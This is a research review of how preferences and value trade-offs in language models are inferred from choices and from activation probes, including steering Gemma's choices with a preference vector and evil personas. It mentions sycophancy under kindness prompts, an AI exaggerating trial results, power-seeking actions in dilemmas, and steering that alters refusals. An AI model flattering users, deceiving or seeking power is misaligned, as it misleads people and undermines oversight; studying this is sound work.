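Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of a disease, and a model must choose between treating and waiting. Let F be the cost of a false alarm (treating a healthy patient) and M the cost of a missed disease. Then

expected cost of treating = 0.7 × F

expected cost of waiting = 0.3 × M

and treating becomes the better choice once M/F exceeds 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A model that treats this patient is acting as if a missed disease were at least 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If it waits when the chance is 10%, the ratio must also be below 0.9/0.1, which is 9. With enough patients at different probabilities, a researcher can narrow the range to a single number.

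That number is a size and not just a ranking, and noise distorts it less than it distorts a utility gap. If choices follow the usual random utility rule with noise β, then for this patient

log [P(treat) / P(wait)] = (0.3 × M − 0.7 × F) / β

Choices reveal the ratio M/F but not the costs M and F separately because, as with utilities, they can't determine the unit in which costs are measured. More noise makes the model's choices less predictable around the switching point but does not move that point.

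The inferred ratio depends on the model's probability estimate. If the model put the chance at 60%, treating would show only that M/F is above 0.67. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore collected each model's probability and decision in separate conversations. The models could also defer the diagnosis, which carried its own penalty. With M at 5 and F at 1, deferring on the 30% patient is best if that penalty is less than 0.7.

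The study drew its cases from patient records on heart disease and diabetes, and from clinicians' probability models of fever in children and colic in crying infants. It tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each model, it fitted the losses that best explained the model's decisions, then counted how often the model had chosen the option with the lowest expected loss, given those losses and its own stated probability. It repeated the count with losses that the model had proposed.

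| Share of decisions that match | Fitted costs, plain question | Fitted costs, model's own probability in the prompt | Costs the model proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 41.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 54.8% |

The percentages for fitted costs measure how well the costs describe the decisions they were fitted to, so they don't show how well the costs would predict new decisions. A trivial policy can also score well, because a model that deferred on every patient would perfectly match a deferral cost of zero. In some of the tasks, the models did defer almost every time.

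When the prompt included the model's own probability estimate, the models deferred less, the fitted cost of deferring rose, and GPT-5 with high reasoning became perfectly consistent. Adding the estimate should have changed little if the models' decisions already relied on it. These models may compare a probability with a threshold when the prompt contains one, and otherwise decide in a less orderly way. Small errors in the stated probabilities matter less, since random noise that shifted them by about 10% changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%.

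Yamin and colleagues present the proposed costs in the last column as the models' reports of their own goals, and conclude that models describe those goals badly. But they asked the models what the relative costs "should be". A model could answer that question well and still decide differently, just as a doctor can recommend a policy without following it. The mismatch is good evidence that an auditor shouldn't infer the weights a model uses from its recommendations, but weaker evidence that the model can't report those weights.

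### Whether instructions move the fitted costs

Yamin and colleagues then stated a set of costs in the prompt and fitted the models' costs again. They measured movement on a logarithmic scale, so a model that started at a ratio of 2 with a target of 8 would be halfway there at 4. The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 with high reasoning came close to the target more often than the other models and moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 moved in the wrong direction in 25% of settings and was the most likely to fall short. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek was the most likely to move in the wrong direction.

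They also tested whether the original fit could predict how much an instruction would help. For each set of stated costs, they calculated how much a model's losses would fall if it kept its beliefs and fully adopted those costs. These forecasts had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs fitted after the instruction, but this is not a forecast, because those costs were fitted to the same decisions. The increase suggests that the original forecasts were off mainly because models only partly adopted the stated costs.

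The same method failed when the researchers gave the models accurate probabilities instead of costs. If beliefs and costs are separate parts of a decision, better probabilities should change only the beliefs. Forecasts that assumed this had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements, compared with 0.75 for forecasts that also allowed the fitted costs to change. A cost ratio fitted to one version of the question is therefore a real magnitude, but it can change when the prompt adds a fact unrelated to costs.

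### Carrying weights from one game to another

A stricter test is to fit the weights in one setting and use them to predict choices in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) did this with three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good, including one where players draw on a shared resource. The weights covered a player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment.

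Mistakes in planning can look like preferences in such games. Suppose taking an extra fish gives a player 1 unit now but makes the others lose 3 units next round, and the player gives the others' payoffs a weight of w relative to its own. If it plans ahead, it takes the fish only when w is below a third. If it looks only at the current round, it takes the fish whatever w is. A researcher who assumes perfect planning would therefore mistake a generous but short-sighted player for a selfish one. To avoid this, Abels and colleagues fitted the weights together with measures of short-sightedness, random lapses and the tendency to repeat the last action.

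They also gave the models 15 standard tests of social and environmental preferences, many from behavioural economics. Weights from these tests did not consistently predict how the models played the games, much as Zhou and Ackerman found that utilities did not predict effort. But weights fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. This is the best evidence so far that fitted weights can carry over to new situations, although the three games share the same four kinds of outcome. Prediction would be much harder between less similar decisions, such as from one about fish to one about a patient.

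### Honesty, kindness and appearances

Some trade-offs show up in wording. Someone who bakes a bad cake and asks how it tastes puts the speaker's honesty in conflict with kindness. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, borrowed a model of polite speech that psychologists had fitted to people. The speaker knows how many stars out of five the cake deserves and picks one of eight descriptions, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". Each description u has a utility

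U(u) = w₁ × I(u) + w₂ × S(u) + w₃ × P(u)

and the speaker picks it with a probability proportional to exp(α × U(u)), where a higher α means less random choices. I is the logarithm of the probability that the listener would then give to the true rating. S is the rating that the listener would expect, so it rewards making people feel good. P measures how well the description conveys the mix of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to be seen as having. A further number, φ, describes that mix, from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information).

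Suppose a speaker is describing a one-star cake and gives no weight to appearances, so w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. A listener who hears "terrible" gives the true rating a probability of 0.8 and expects 1.2 stars, while one who hears "not amazing" gives it 0.3 and expects 2.3 stars. "Terrible" scores 0.98 higher on information and 1.1 lower on kindness, so the speaker should prefer it only if w₁ is above about 0.53. As in the medical example, the researcher finds the weight from the point at which the choice switches.

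These weights have magnitudes, but the magnitudes depend on the units of the terms they multiply. If S, the kindness term, counted stars out of ten instead of five, its values would double and its fitted weight would have to fall relative to the others. Equal weights on I and S therefore don't mean that honesty and kindness matter equally to a model's choices. Comparing weights across models or stages of training is safer because the units stay the same.

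Murthy and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with and without reasoning. A small reasoning budget raised φ by about 0.23, shifting weight towards information, and a larger budget had no measurable further effect. Telling a model to be informative or kind shifted its weights much more than the same request shifted people's. When told to make someone feel good, models put more weight on appearances and less on information, which the researchers suggest is a sign of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

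The fitted weights also predicted answers that the researchers had held back, with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. Random weights are a weak baseline, and the held-back answers came from the same kinds of scene. The result shows that the weights summarise how a model talks about cakes, poems and presentations, but not whether they would predict honesty in other settings, such as a financial report.

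To see how training changes the weights, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two collections of preferred answers with two training algorithms, for eight runs in total. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback, a collection that favours truthfulness and following instructions, led to more weight on information. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which puts more emphasis on avoiding harm, generally led to more weight on kindness. The starting model had a larger effect than either collection. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama throughout, and training on the same feedback did not make their weights converge. Both models had already been through their developers' instruction training, so the difference may not come from their original training text alone.

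### From weights to rankings of values

Many dilemmas have no natural units, so researchers often count which value wins. For LitmusValues, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, tested more than 20 models on 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one dilemma, an AI system must decide whether to report another AI that has exaggerated the results of a medical trial. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled each action with the values behind it, drawn from a list of 16. When a model chose an action, the values behind that action counted as beating those behind the other. The researchers then converted these wins into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

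The gap between two values' Elo ratings corresponds to the odds that one beats the other, so it measures how strong the preference is. But Chiu and colleagues mostly report ranks, which don't show the size of the gap. Privacy ranked first or second in every developer's flagship model, while Care ranked in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about tenth for GPT-4.1. When asked directly which values mattered more, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both placed Privacy 14th, and their stated rankings correlated slightly negatively with the rankings inferred from their choices. The rankings also depended on who was affected. Privacy ranked about six places higher when it concerned people than when it concerned other AI systems.

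The researchers hoped that value rankings could warn of dangerous behaviour. In the dilemmas, actions that expressed Truthfulness were 78% less likely to involve seeking power, and actions that expressed Creativity were 2.9 times as likely. This is weak evidence that value rankings predict behaviour, because Claude assigned both the value labels and the risk labels to the same actions. The association may only reflect how Claude wrote and labelled the dilemmas.

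A better test compared 28 models on HarmBench, a separate benchmark that measures whether models comply with harmful requests. Models with higher ratings for Privacy, Truthfulness and Respect tended to be safer (correlations of 0.40 to 0.51), while those with higher ratings for Care, Learning and Sustainability tended to be less safe (−0.48 to −0.55). So the ratings carry some information about behaviour outside the dilemmas, but they distinguish between models and don't predict what one model will choose in a new dilemma. Thorough safety training could also raise a model's Privacy rating and make it safer on HarmBench without either causing the other.

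More recent models also change their priorities with the situation. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao et al., 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro, with a method called CFProbe. It sets ten basic human values against one another in 36 scenarios, such as a government plan for mass surveillance that pits security against independence. GPT-4o rated how far each response acted on a value, on a scale from 1 to 6.

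Zhang and colleagues had each model answer neutrally, in a role that favoured a given value, and in a role that opposed it. The scores fell in the expected order for 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, and scores in the two roles differed by 2.46 points on average. They also told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to treat a single value as supreme, and that value ranked first every time, even when it had previously ranked last.

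These scores are graded, but they measure how strongly a text expresses a value, which may differ from how much it would take to outweigh that value. A model playing a security official, for example, may argue well for surveillance because the role calls for it. The limits of this flexibility are better evidence of preference strength. When the prompt invited criticism of a value, all ten models still spoke at least neutrally of independence and of universalism (concern for all people and nature), but they all spoke negatively of power and tradition. Even so, independence tended to lose priority when the prompt demanded an immediate, binding choice, so a value that a model defends in words can still give way in a decision. The study did not test whether scores from one set of scenarios predict choices in another.

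Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, propose representing a model's priorities among instructions and values as a graph. Each instruction or value is a point, and an arrow runs from A to B if the model favours A over B in a given context. The arrow might run from creativity to accuracy for a novelist, and the other way for a researcher. The arrows can also form a loop, which no single ranking could represent. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiment. Each arrow shows only the direction of a priority, so it would need a number attached to distinguish a firm priority from one that a small change of context would reverse.

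### How far the format shapes the answer

All of these methods assume that a model's answers reflect its trade-off weights more than they reflect the form of the question. *Randomness, Not Representation* gives reasons to doubt this. It tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on survey questions about social values, changing only the order of the options or whether the model answered with a number or in words. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

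They then had models judge job applicants' cover letters, rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions. So did casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. In their test comparing lives from different countries, GPT-4o chose the neutral midpoint for every pair when the scale had one.

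A smaller experiment suggests that changing the answer format affects the size of a model's preferences more than their direction. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between twelve tasks, including doing nothing, that ranged from designing a deep-sea creature to engineering a lethal virus. They answered either in free text or in a fixed format that forced a choice. The experimenter fitted Bradley-Terry ratings with "do nothing" set to zero. Each task's rating had the same sign in both models and both formats, but the ratings differed in size, sometimes substantially. Part of this difference may be due to noise, since Bradley-Terry ratings move further from zero when a format makes answers more consistent. Refusals also contributed, because both models often declined to choose between two harmful tasks in free text.

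The experiment directly tested whether ratings measure how much a model favours each task. If they do, the rating of two tasks in a row should be close to the sum of their separate ratings. The sums correlated with the ratings of the pairs, which a ranking alone would not guarantee. But Haiku rated doing nothing below many single tasks and above sequences of those same tasks, which can't happen if the ratings simply add. Haiku may prefer doing a single task to doing nothing, but still choose nothing over two tasks.

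### What choices cannot settle

Even perfectly stable weights would not show how a model produces its choices. Three models could all switch from waiting to treating when the chance of disease reaches 30%, each for a different reason. One estimates the probability and weighs it against the harms of each error. Another estimates the probability and applies a fixed 30% cutoff, without representing those harms. The third counts warning signs in the patient's record and never computes a probability. All three yield the same fitted ratio of 2.3, but only the first contains anything like a trade-off weight.

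Changing the situation can distinguish these models. If the treatment became four times safer, the first model should start treating at a chance of about 10%, while the other two would behave as before. Yamin and colleagues came close to this test by stating new costs in the prompt, but a model can calculate with costs it has just read without using any of its own at other times. They acknowledge that their method describes only observable behaviour, not the mechanisms behind it. To find out whether a model has such a trade-off weight without being given one, researchers need to look for it in the activations and test whether changing it shifts the chance at which the model starts treating.

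## A preference vector for tasks in Gemma and Qwen

Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences in the activations of two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B, and then tried to change the models' choices by changing those activations. They wanted to know whether the models have evaluative representations, meaning internal representations of how good an option is to the model in its present context. Some theories hold that moral status requires such representations, which partly motivated the study, but the experiments concern only how the models choose.

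Gilg and colleagues call a direction in the activations evaluative if it predicts what the model prefers, changes when the model's preference changes, and alters the model's choices when a researcher pushes the activations along it. They report all three properties in Gemma but only the first two in Qwen.

### From choices to a direction

The study used 6,000 tasks from five public collections: real requests to ChatGPT, general instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that set one value against another. The model received two tasks at a time and had to choose one and complete it. Its choice therefore had a small consequence, unlike a model's answers to questions about asteroids and lives saved, such as those in *Utility Engineering*.

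The researchers then used Thurstone's model to fit a utility to each task. Gilg described an earlier version of the work in an online post, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*. In that version, about 15 comparisons per task gave stable utilities, and the results of three repeat runs correlated at 0.94 with the originals.

To build the probe, the researchers gave the model each task on its own, with no second option and no question about choosing. They recorded the residual stream at the end-of-turn token, the marker that closes the user's message. (For Qwen they used the last token before the reply.) At that point the model has processed the whole task but has not begun to answer. In Gemma, the residual stream holds 5,376 numbers at each token, and the researchers had only 4,000 tasks for fitting the weights, so an unrestricted probe could match every training utility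 exactly and still fail on new tasks. They used ridge regression, which picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ (μᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

where μᵢ is the fitted utility of task i, xᵢ is its list of activations, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The second term penalises large weights, and α sets how heavily. Another 1,000 tasks served to choose α, and the last 1,000 to test the result. The fitted w is the preference vector.

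The probe scores each task separately because its input is a single task. Suppose it gives the poem 2.1 and the equation 1.4. The researcher then subtracts one score from the other to get the gap of 0.7, using two runs that each included only one of the tasks. As with the Llama probes in *Utility Engineering*, the activations contain no finished choice for the probe to detect. One reader of the post suggested that the probe might be picking up which text was likely to appear in the answer. Gilg, who posts as gilg_oscar, replied that the probe cannot score one task relative to another.

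That answers the objection for comparisons, but the probe could still be partly detecting whether the model is about to refuse. Every prompt is a request to carry out the task, so the activations at its end probably also carry information about the coming reply, including whether it will be a refusal. Gemma's choices rank harmful requests near the bottom, so a probe that detected only upcoming refusals would predict some of the utilities, though it would not help to rank a poem against an equation.

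### Predictions on new tasks

On held-out tasks, the probe's scores correlated at 0.87 with Gemma's utilities and 0.94 with Qwen's. The utilities for this test came from a separate round of choices. The researchers also sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 and tested it on the one left out. The correlations fell only to 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen, so the probe does not depend on learning which topics the model likes.

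Unlike the accuracy figures in *Utility Engineering*, these correlations depend on the distances between scores. But the tasks range from short stories to advice on bribery, and such a wide range can again hide errors in predicting small differences between scores. In the earlier post, a probe with a correlation of 0.86 predicted the winner in 77% of pairs. The fitted utilities predicted only about 87% because Gemma's choices were noisy. The probe's accuracy was ten points lower than that, presumably mostly because of errors on close pairs.

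To test how much of this could come from the text alone, the post first used a small encoder with 22 million parameters as a baseline. It reached 0.35 on unseen topics, against 0.82 for the probe. A reader objected that this encoder was too weak for a fair comparison. Gilg then tried an encoder with 8 billion parameters, which came close to a probe on the pre-trained version of Gemma (the model before its chat training). That probe had reached 0.63. The paper uses the larger encoder, and both models' probes still beat it, by a wider margin on unseen topics. But a good part of the probe's accuracy comes from what the tasks are like, because a probe at Gemma's second layer, where the model has hardly begun to process the text, already reached about 0.6.

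The pre-trained model's result complicates the evaluative interpretation, because a model without chat training has no settled preferences. It may have complex descriptive features that correlate with what chat models prefer. Or it may represent what the character it is currently playing would value, an ability that chat training then uses. The talk slides *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* favour the second explanation, attributing the effect more to persona modelling than to reinforcement learning. Gilg also raised the possibility that the chat model's probe does better simply because chat training teaches a model to gather information about a message at the point where the message ends.

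The probe also scored true statements higher than false ones, though it was trained on neither. Gilg and colleagues gave each model 500 true and 500 false statements about facts that both models had learned. The gap was 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves, a random true statement would outscore a random false one about 91% of the time in Gemma and 82% in Qwen. The direction therefore covers more than a preference for certain tasks, and might represent goodness in general, or correctness. However, the text encoder separated true from false about as well, which weakens this result as evidence of evaluation.

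### When the preference changes and the task does not

To change the models' preferences without changing the tasks, the researchers prompted the models with sentences such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese". They wrote a positive and a negative prompt for each of eight subjects, including cats, gardening and rainy weather. For every task, they then measured how much the prompt changed the model's chance of choosing that task and the probe's score for it. On tasks about the named subject, the two changes had a correlation of 0.95, and the effect appeared in both Gemma and Qwen.

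A correlation that high could come mostly from whether each prompt was positive or negative. If every "adore" prompt raised the scores and choice rates by similar amounts and every "hate" prompt lowered them, the points would form two clusters, and the correlation would be high even with no relationship inside either cluster. For the correlation to reach 0.95 that way, the distance between the clusters would have to be nearly nine times the spread within each one (if the spread is equal on both measures), which is possible with prompts this emphatic. Another result in the earlier post is harder to explain this way. The researchers fitted new utilities to all the choices that Gemma made under each prompt. These utilities had a correlation of only 0.11 with Gemma's usual ones, but the original probe predicted them at 0.63 when applied to activations recorded under the new prompt.

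The most informative version set two preferences against each other by using tasks that presented the prompt's subject in an unrelated form, such as a maths problem about cheese. In the first design, the prompt mentioned only the subject, so "you hate cheese" worked against Gemma's usual liking for maths. In the second, one prompt in each pair said that the model loved cheese and found maths tedious, and its partner said the reverse. There were 48 such conditions. Changes in score correlated with changes in choice rate at 0.86 in the first design and 0.88 in the second.

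This is the closest the study comes to testing trade-offs, because the prompt states both preferences but not which is stronger. Suppose the love of cheese adds 2 to a task's value and the dislike of maths subtracts 3. The maths problem about cheese then loses 1, and Gemma should choose it less often than before. If the love of cheese adds 3 and the dislike of maths subtracts 2, the same problem gains 1, and Gemma should choose it more often. The direction of the change depends on how much weight the model gives each preference, so a probe that matches the choices must be reading something computed after the model combines the two.

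However, the score reflects only the total, so a net gain of 1 could be 3 minus 2 or 10 minus 9. The prompts also told Gemma only that it loved or loathed things, never that it liked cheese a little, for example. A series of prompts running from "mildly fond of" to "obsessed with" would show whether one preference starts to outweigh the other at the same point in the scores as in the choices. The correlations also cover tasks that involve either the subject or the task type in the prompt, so some of the agreement may come from tasks where only one preference applied.

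In the subtlest of these tests, the researchers changed only one sentence of a ten-sentence biography in the prompt. For instance, one version described a fascination with TED talks on AI, and another called the talks painfully dull. The researchers then ranked 50 tasks by how much the probe's score differed between the two versions. The task that matched the changed sentence ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Across all 50 tasks, changes in score correlated with changes in choice at 0.62 on Gemma and 0.63 on Qwen. The probe was thus very good at identifying which task a preference affects, and moderately good at predicting the size of the change.

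### Harmful tasks under an evil persona

Gilg and colleagues also gave the models a persona whose preferences conflict with their training. The prompt describes Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and wrote a compliant reply to each. They placed each reply in the conversation as if the model had produced it, and read the probe at the end of the reply. For comparison, they ran the text encoder on the same conversations, including the persona prompt.

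| Average score of harmful tasks minus harmless ones | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

With no persona, both Gemma's probe and the encoder's scored harmless tasks higher than harmful ones. Under the evil persona, only Gemma's probe scored harmful tasks higher. Another persona, an AI called Aura that believes it has an inner life, narrowed the gap in Gemma's scores without reversing it, so not every persona prompt causes the reversal.

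The encoder's gap did shrink by about two thirds, so a system that makes no choices can detect a large part of the change from the text. Gemma's activations differ only in that their gap crossed zero. That reversal is also fragile, since it occurred cleanly only on Gemma and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message in both models, and at the end of the reply on Qwen, the gap narrowed towards zero without crossing it. At the end of the user's message, the encoder was even better than the preference vector at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones. The encoder's scores also reversed when the researchers ran a similar test on true and false statements with a prompt that ordered the model to lie, so a sign flip alone does not prove evaluation.

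### Steering Gemma's choices

To test whether the preference vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues put two tasks in the prompt, added the vector to the residual stream at every token of one task, and subtracted it at every token of the other. As the amount added to a task's tokens went from −6% to +6% of the residual stream's average norm at that layer, Gemma's chance of choosing that task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random vector of the same norm had no effect. The preference vector worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless, where Gemma's preference is normally strong. It also affects whether Gemma refuses requests.

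In the earlier post, the same kind of steering had shifted choices by only about 17%. Several things changed in between:

- The post used the direction from layer 31, where the probe predicts well. The paper steers at layer 23, which the researchers picked after trying 20 layers.
- The post's figure is for a push of 3% and the paper's for 6%.
- The post used 300 pairs on which Gemma chose each task between 20% and 80% of the time. The paper uses 150 pairs with a balance of harmful and harmless tasks.

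The layer is probably the main reason. Steering worked well only between layers 17 and 26, and another experiment suggests why. The researchers ran a pair of tasks in reverse order, copied the activations at the end-of-turn token, and pasted them into a run with the original order. This often flipped Gemma's choice, but only at later layers, mainly 28 to 34. By layer 31, Gemma seems to have moved much of the information it uses to choose from the task tokens to the end of the message, so steering the task tokens there is too late to have much effect.

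The choice of pairs may also have mattered. The post pooled choices from both task orders when it selected borderline pairs, so a pair on which Gemma always chose the first task would count as an even split. On such a pair, steering would have had to overcome a strong position bias rather than a weak preference.

In a follow-up to the copying experiment, the pasted activations flipped 84% of choices. Renaming the tasks from A and B to 1 and 2 lowered this to 75%, and replacing both tasks with unrelated ones lowered it to 31%. By the end of the message, Gemma appears to have stored which task it will do and, less strongly, which position that task is in. It may also have stored how strongly it prefers that task over the other, but swapping whole sets of activations cannot show that.

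The choice rate rose steadily with the size of the push, but equal pushes did not always have equal effects. When the researchers steered only one of two harmless tasks, a strong enough downward push made Gemma reject it every time, while an upward push hardly made Gemma choose it more often. They suggest that Gemma already values ordinary tasks about as highly as it can. If so, the scale is compressed at the top, and a gap between two well-liked tasks does not mean the same as an equal gap lower down.

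A sharper test would check whether the push needed to reverse a choice is proportional to the gap between the two tasks' fitted utilities. If the direction encodes preference strength, tasks 2 units apart should need about twice the push of tasks 1 unit apart. Gilg and colleagues group their results by whether the tasks are harmful, not by the size of this gap. At the largest pushes, every group is also close to 0% or 100%, which hides differences in strength.

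### Signs that the model has other routes

Steering alone cannot show how much Gemma normally relies on the preference vector, so the researchers removed it by subtracting its component from the residual stream at every token. Gemma's most frequent choice stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs, even when they did this at layer 23. Removing a random direction had more effect, leaving 75% to 97% of choices unchanged. This is odd, since a random direction should carry little specific information.

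Gilg and colleagues think the information is spread over enough other directions that the model can work without this one. They also say that one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a part of the residual stream for its removal to matter. Under either explanation, intervening on the preference vector can change Gemma's choices, but Gemma doesn't need the vector to make them. An auditor who found the vector inactive therefore couldn't conclude that Gemma had no preference.

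Other directions also predict preferences. The researchers trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The later probes did almost as well as the first on tasks from familiar topics but were far less accurate on unseen topics, and the researchers conclude that these probes rely on facts specific to each topic. This difference would set the original vector apart, but the second direction predicted preferences under a range of persona prompts nearly as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58. A direction that fails on new topics can therefore still predict preferences when the persona changes, which makes changing the persona a less demanding test than it seems.

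Steering failed on Qwen, even though its probe is more accurate than Gemma's. In a trial on ten pairs at six layers, pushing in opposite directions changed the choice rate by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma. Pushes up to 40 times larger changed it by 5 to 17 points, with no clear trend. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a small selection of its subnetworks, and earlier research has found that steering with a single direction works less well in such models. Ten pairs are too few to show more than the absence of an effect like Gemma's.

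It is not unusual for the best direction for reading a property from a model's activations to differ from the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness and sentiment in three smaller models, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared a range of directions while holding constant how much each disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text. The range ran from the mean difference, which is the average activation for positive examples minus the average for negative ones, to a direction that discounts whatever varies a lot within each group and so separates the groups better. In all three models, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for reading. One could therefore try steering Qwen with the difference between its average activations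 for well-liked and disliked tasks. The choice of direction cannot be the whole explanation, though, since a probe's direction steered Gemma 3 27B very well.

### One probe for several personas

The evil persona raises the question of whether the vector is specific to the default persona, the Assistant, or whether Gemma uses the same direction for any character it plays. Gilg and colleagues chose six personas with clearly different preferences: a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, Aura and the evil Damien Kross. They fitted a separate set of utilities for each, then applied the probe they had trained on the Assistant to activations recorded under each persona.

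A probe that only recovered what the Assistant would like would predict a persona's utilities no better than the Assistant's own utilities do, so the correlation between the two sets of utilities is the baseline. For the evil persona this baseline was −0.146, so such a probe should get that persona's preferences slightly backwards. The actual probe's scores had a correlation of +0.243 with the evil persona's utilities. The probe did better than the baseline for all six personas, and probes trained on any one persona and tested on any other also did better than their own baselines.

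This is good evidence that Gemma reuses something between personas, but a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. The result may also be sensitive to details of the setup, since the correlation was −0.16 in the earlier post, which used another version of the same character and a probe from a neighbouring layer and token.

The probes also remained strongly biased towards the persona they were trained on. When the researchers applied a probe trained on one of the six personas to another, its scores correlated on average at 0.67 with the utilities of the training persona and only 0.43 with those of the persona it was applied to. A separate study, *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, also found that models encode traits such as assertiveness differently under different personas. With the number of tasks fixed at 2,000,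 increasing the number of training personas from one to four raised the average correlation on a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71.

Steering transferred across personas more completely than prediction did. Pushing the two tasks in opposite directions along the Assistant's vector moved the average chance of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to about 95% across the six personas. In open conversation, a positive push made the evil persona more evil but left the Assistant at the bottom of the same evilness scale. The direction apparently has no fixed content, and its effect depends on which persona is active.

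These personas all came from prompts, and the evidence is mixed for personas created by training. On eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each trained to have a character such as sarcastic or loving, a probe from the ordinary model beat the baseline every time. It also beat the baseline on a version trained to give subtly malicious advice, whose utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the ordinary model's utilities and +0.25 with the probe's scores. But when the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, the scores from the Assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities. Scores from a probe trained on the sadist had a correlation of only +0.05 with the Assistant's utilities. Each probe worked well on the persona it was trained on (0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist), so both sets of preferences were readable, but not with the same probe.

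The two cases differ in the model, its size and the kind of training, and any of these could explain the different results. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Gilg and colleagues called the preference representation "largely shared" across personas. In the latest version of the paper, they say only that some preference information transfers, which fits these results better.

### Evaluation or compliance

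Every test of whether the vector tracks the model's preferences changed those preferences by telling the model what to like or who to be. The vector might therefore represent how well a task fits the prompt rather than how good the task seems to the model. A cheese task would then score high after "you adore cheese" because the prompt seems to ask for it, and a cruel reply would score high under the Damien Kross persona because it is in character.

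Gilg and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the vector simply measures compliance with the persona prompt. They fitted it on the Assistant with no persona prompt, so nothing in the fitting rewarded a measure of compliance, although they admit that such a measure could still correlate with the Assistant's preferences. The vector also predicts preferences in the Llama models whose characters came from training, where there is no persona prompt to comply with. When steered, the evil persona chose whichever task received the upward push, even if it was the helpful one. If the vector simply strengthened obedience to the prompt, pushing on either task should have moved the persona towards the harmful one. The steering result held, with a slightly smaller effect, when the persona prompt came in an earlier message.

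The steering result rules out a general increase in obedience, but the vector could still label individual tasks. If it meant "this is the task my role calls for", adding it to a helpful task would lead even the evil persona to choose that task. The vector might only mean "attend to this task". Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not exclude every explanation based on following instructions or on how prominent a task is in the prompt.

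The maths problems about cheese are the better reply to the objection that the score only tracks an instruction. A prompt that expresses love for cheese and boredom with maths does not say what to do with a task that involves both, so the model has to work out a balance, and the score follows that balance. This rules out the simple form of the objection, but Gemma could still be working out what a character with those tastes would choose, with the vector representing the result. For predicting behaviour, this hardly differs from evaluation, since the character's choices are the model's choices. The difference would matter if the model played the role without having its tastes.

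An experiment could test whether the vector represents what the model likes or what it is supposed to do by giving it a taste and an instruction that conflict. The prompt might say that the model adores cheese but must pick the other task whenever cheese comes up. If the scores of cheese tasks rose while the model stopped choosing them, the vector would represent liking, and the size of the rise might indicate how strong a preference the instruction had to overcome. If the scores fell along with the choices, the vector would represent what the model is supposed to do.

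## Emotion and valence directions that track an option's appeal

Gilg and colleagues trained their probe on a model's choices, so it was built to track preference. If a direction found without using choices also predicted them, that would be separate evidence that models represent how appealing an option is. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). The researchers used short stories to derive directions for emotions such as bliss and hostility, then tested whether these directions predicted and changed which activities Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred.

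### From stories to directions

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud". For each emotion, they had Claude write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in all. Characters in the stories feel the emotion, but Claude was not to name it. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) describes both this method and a replication on a smaller model.

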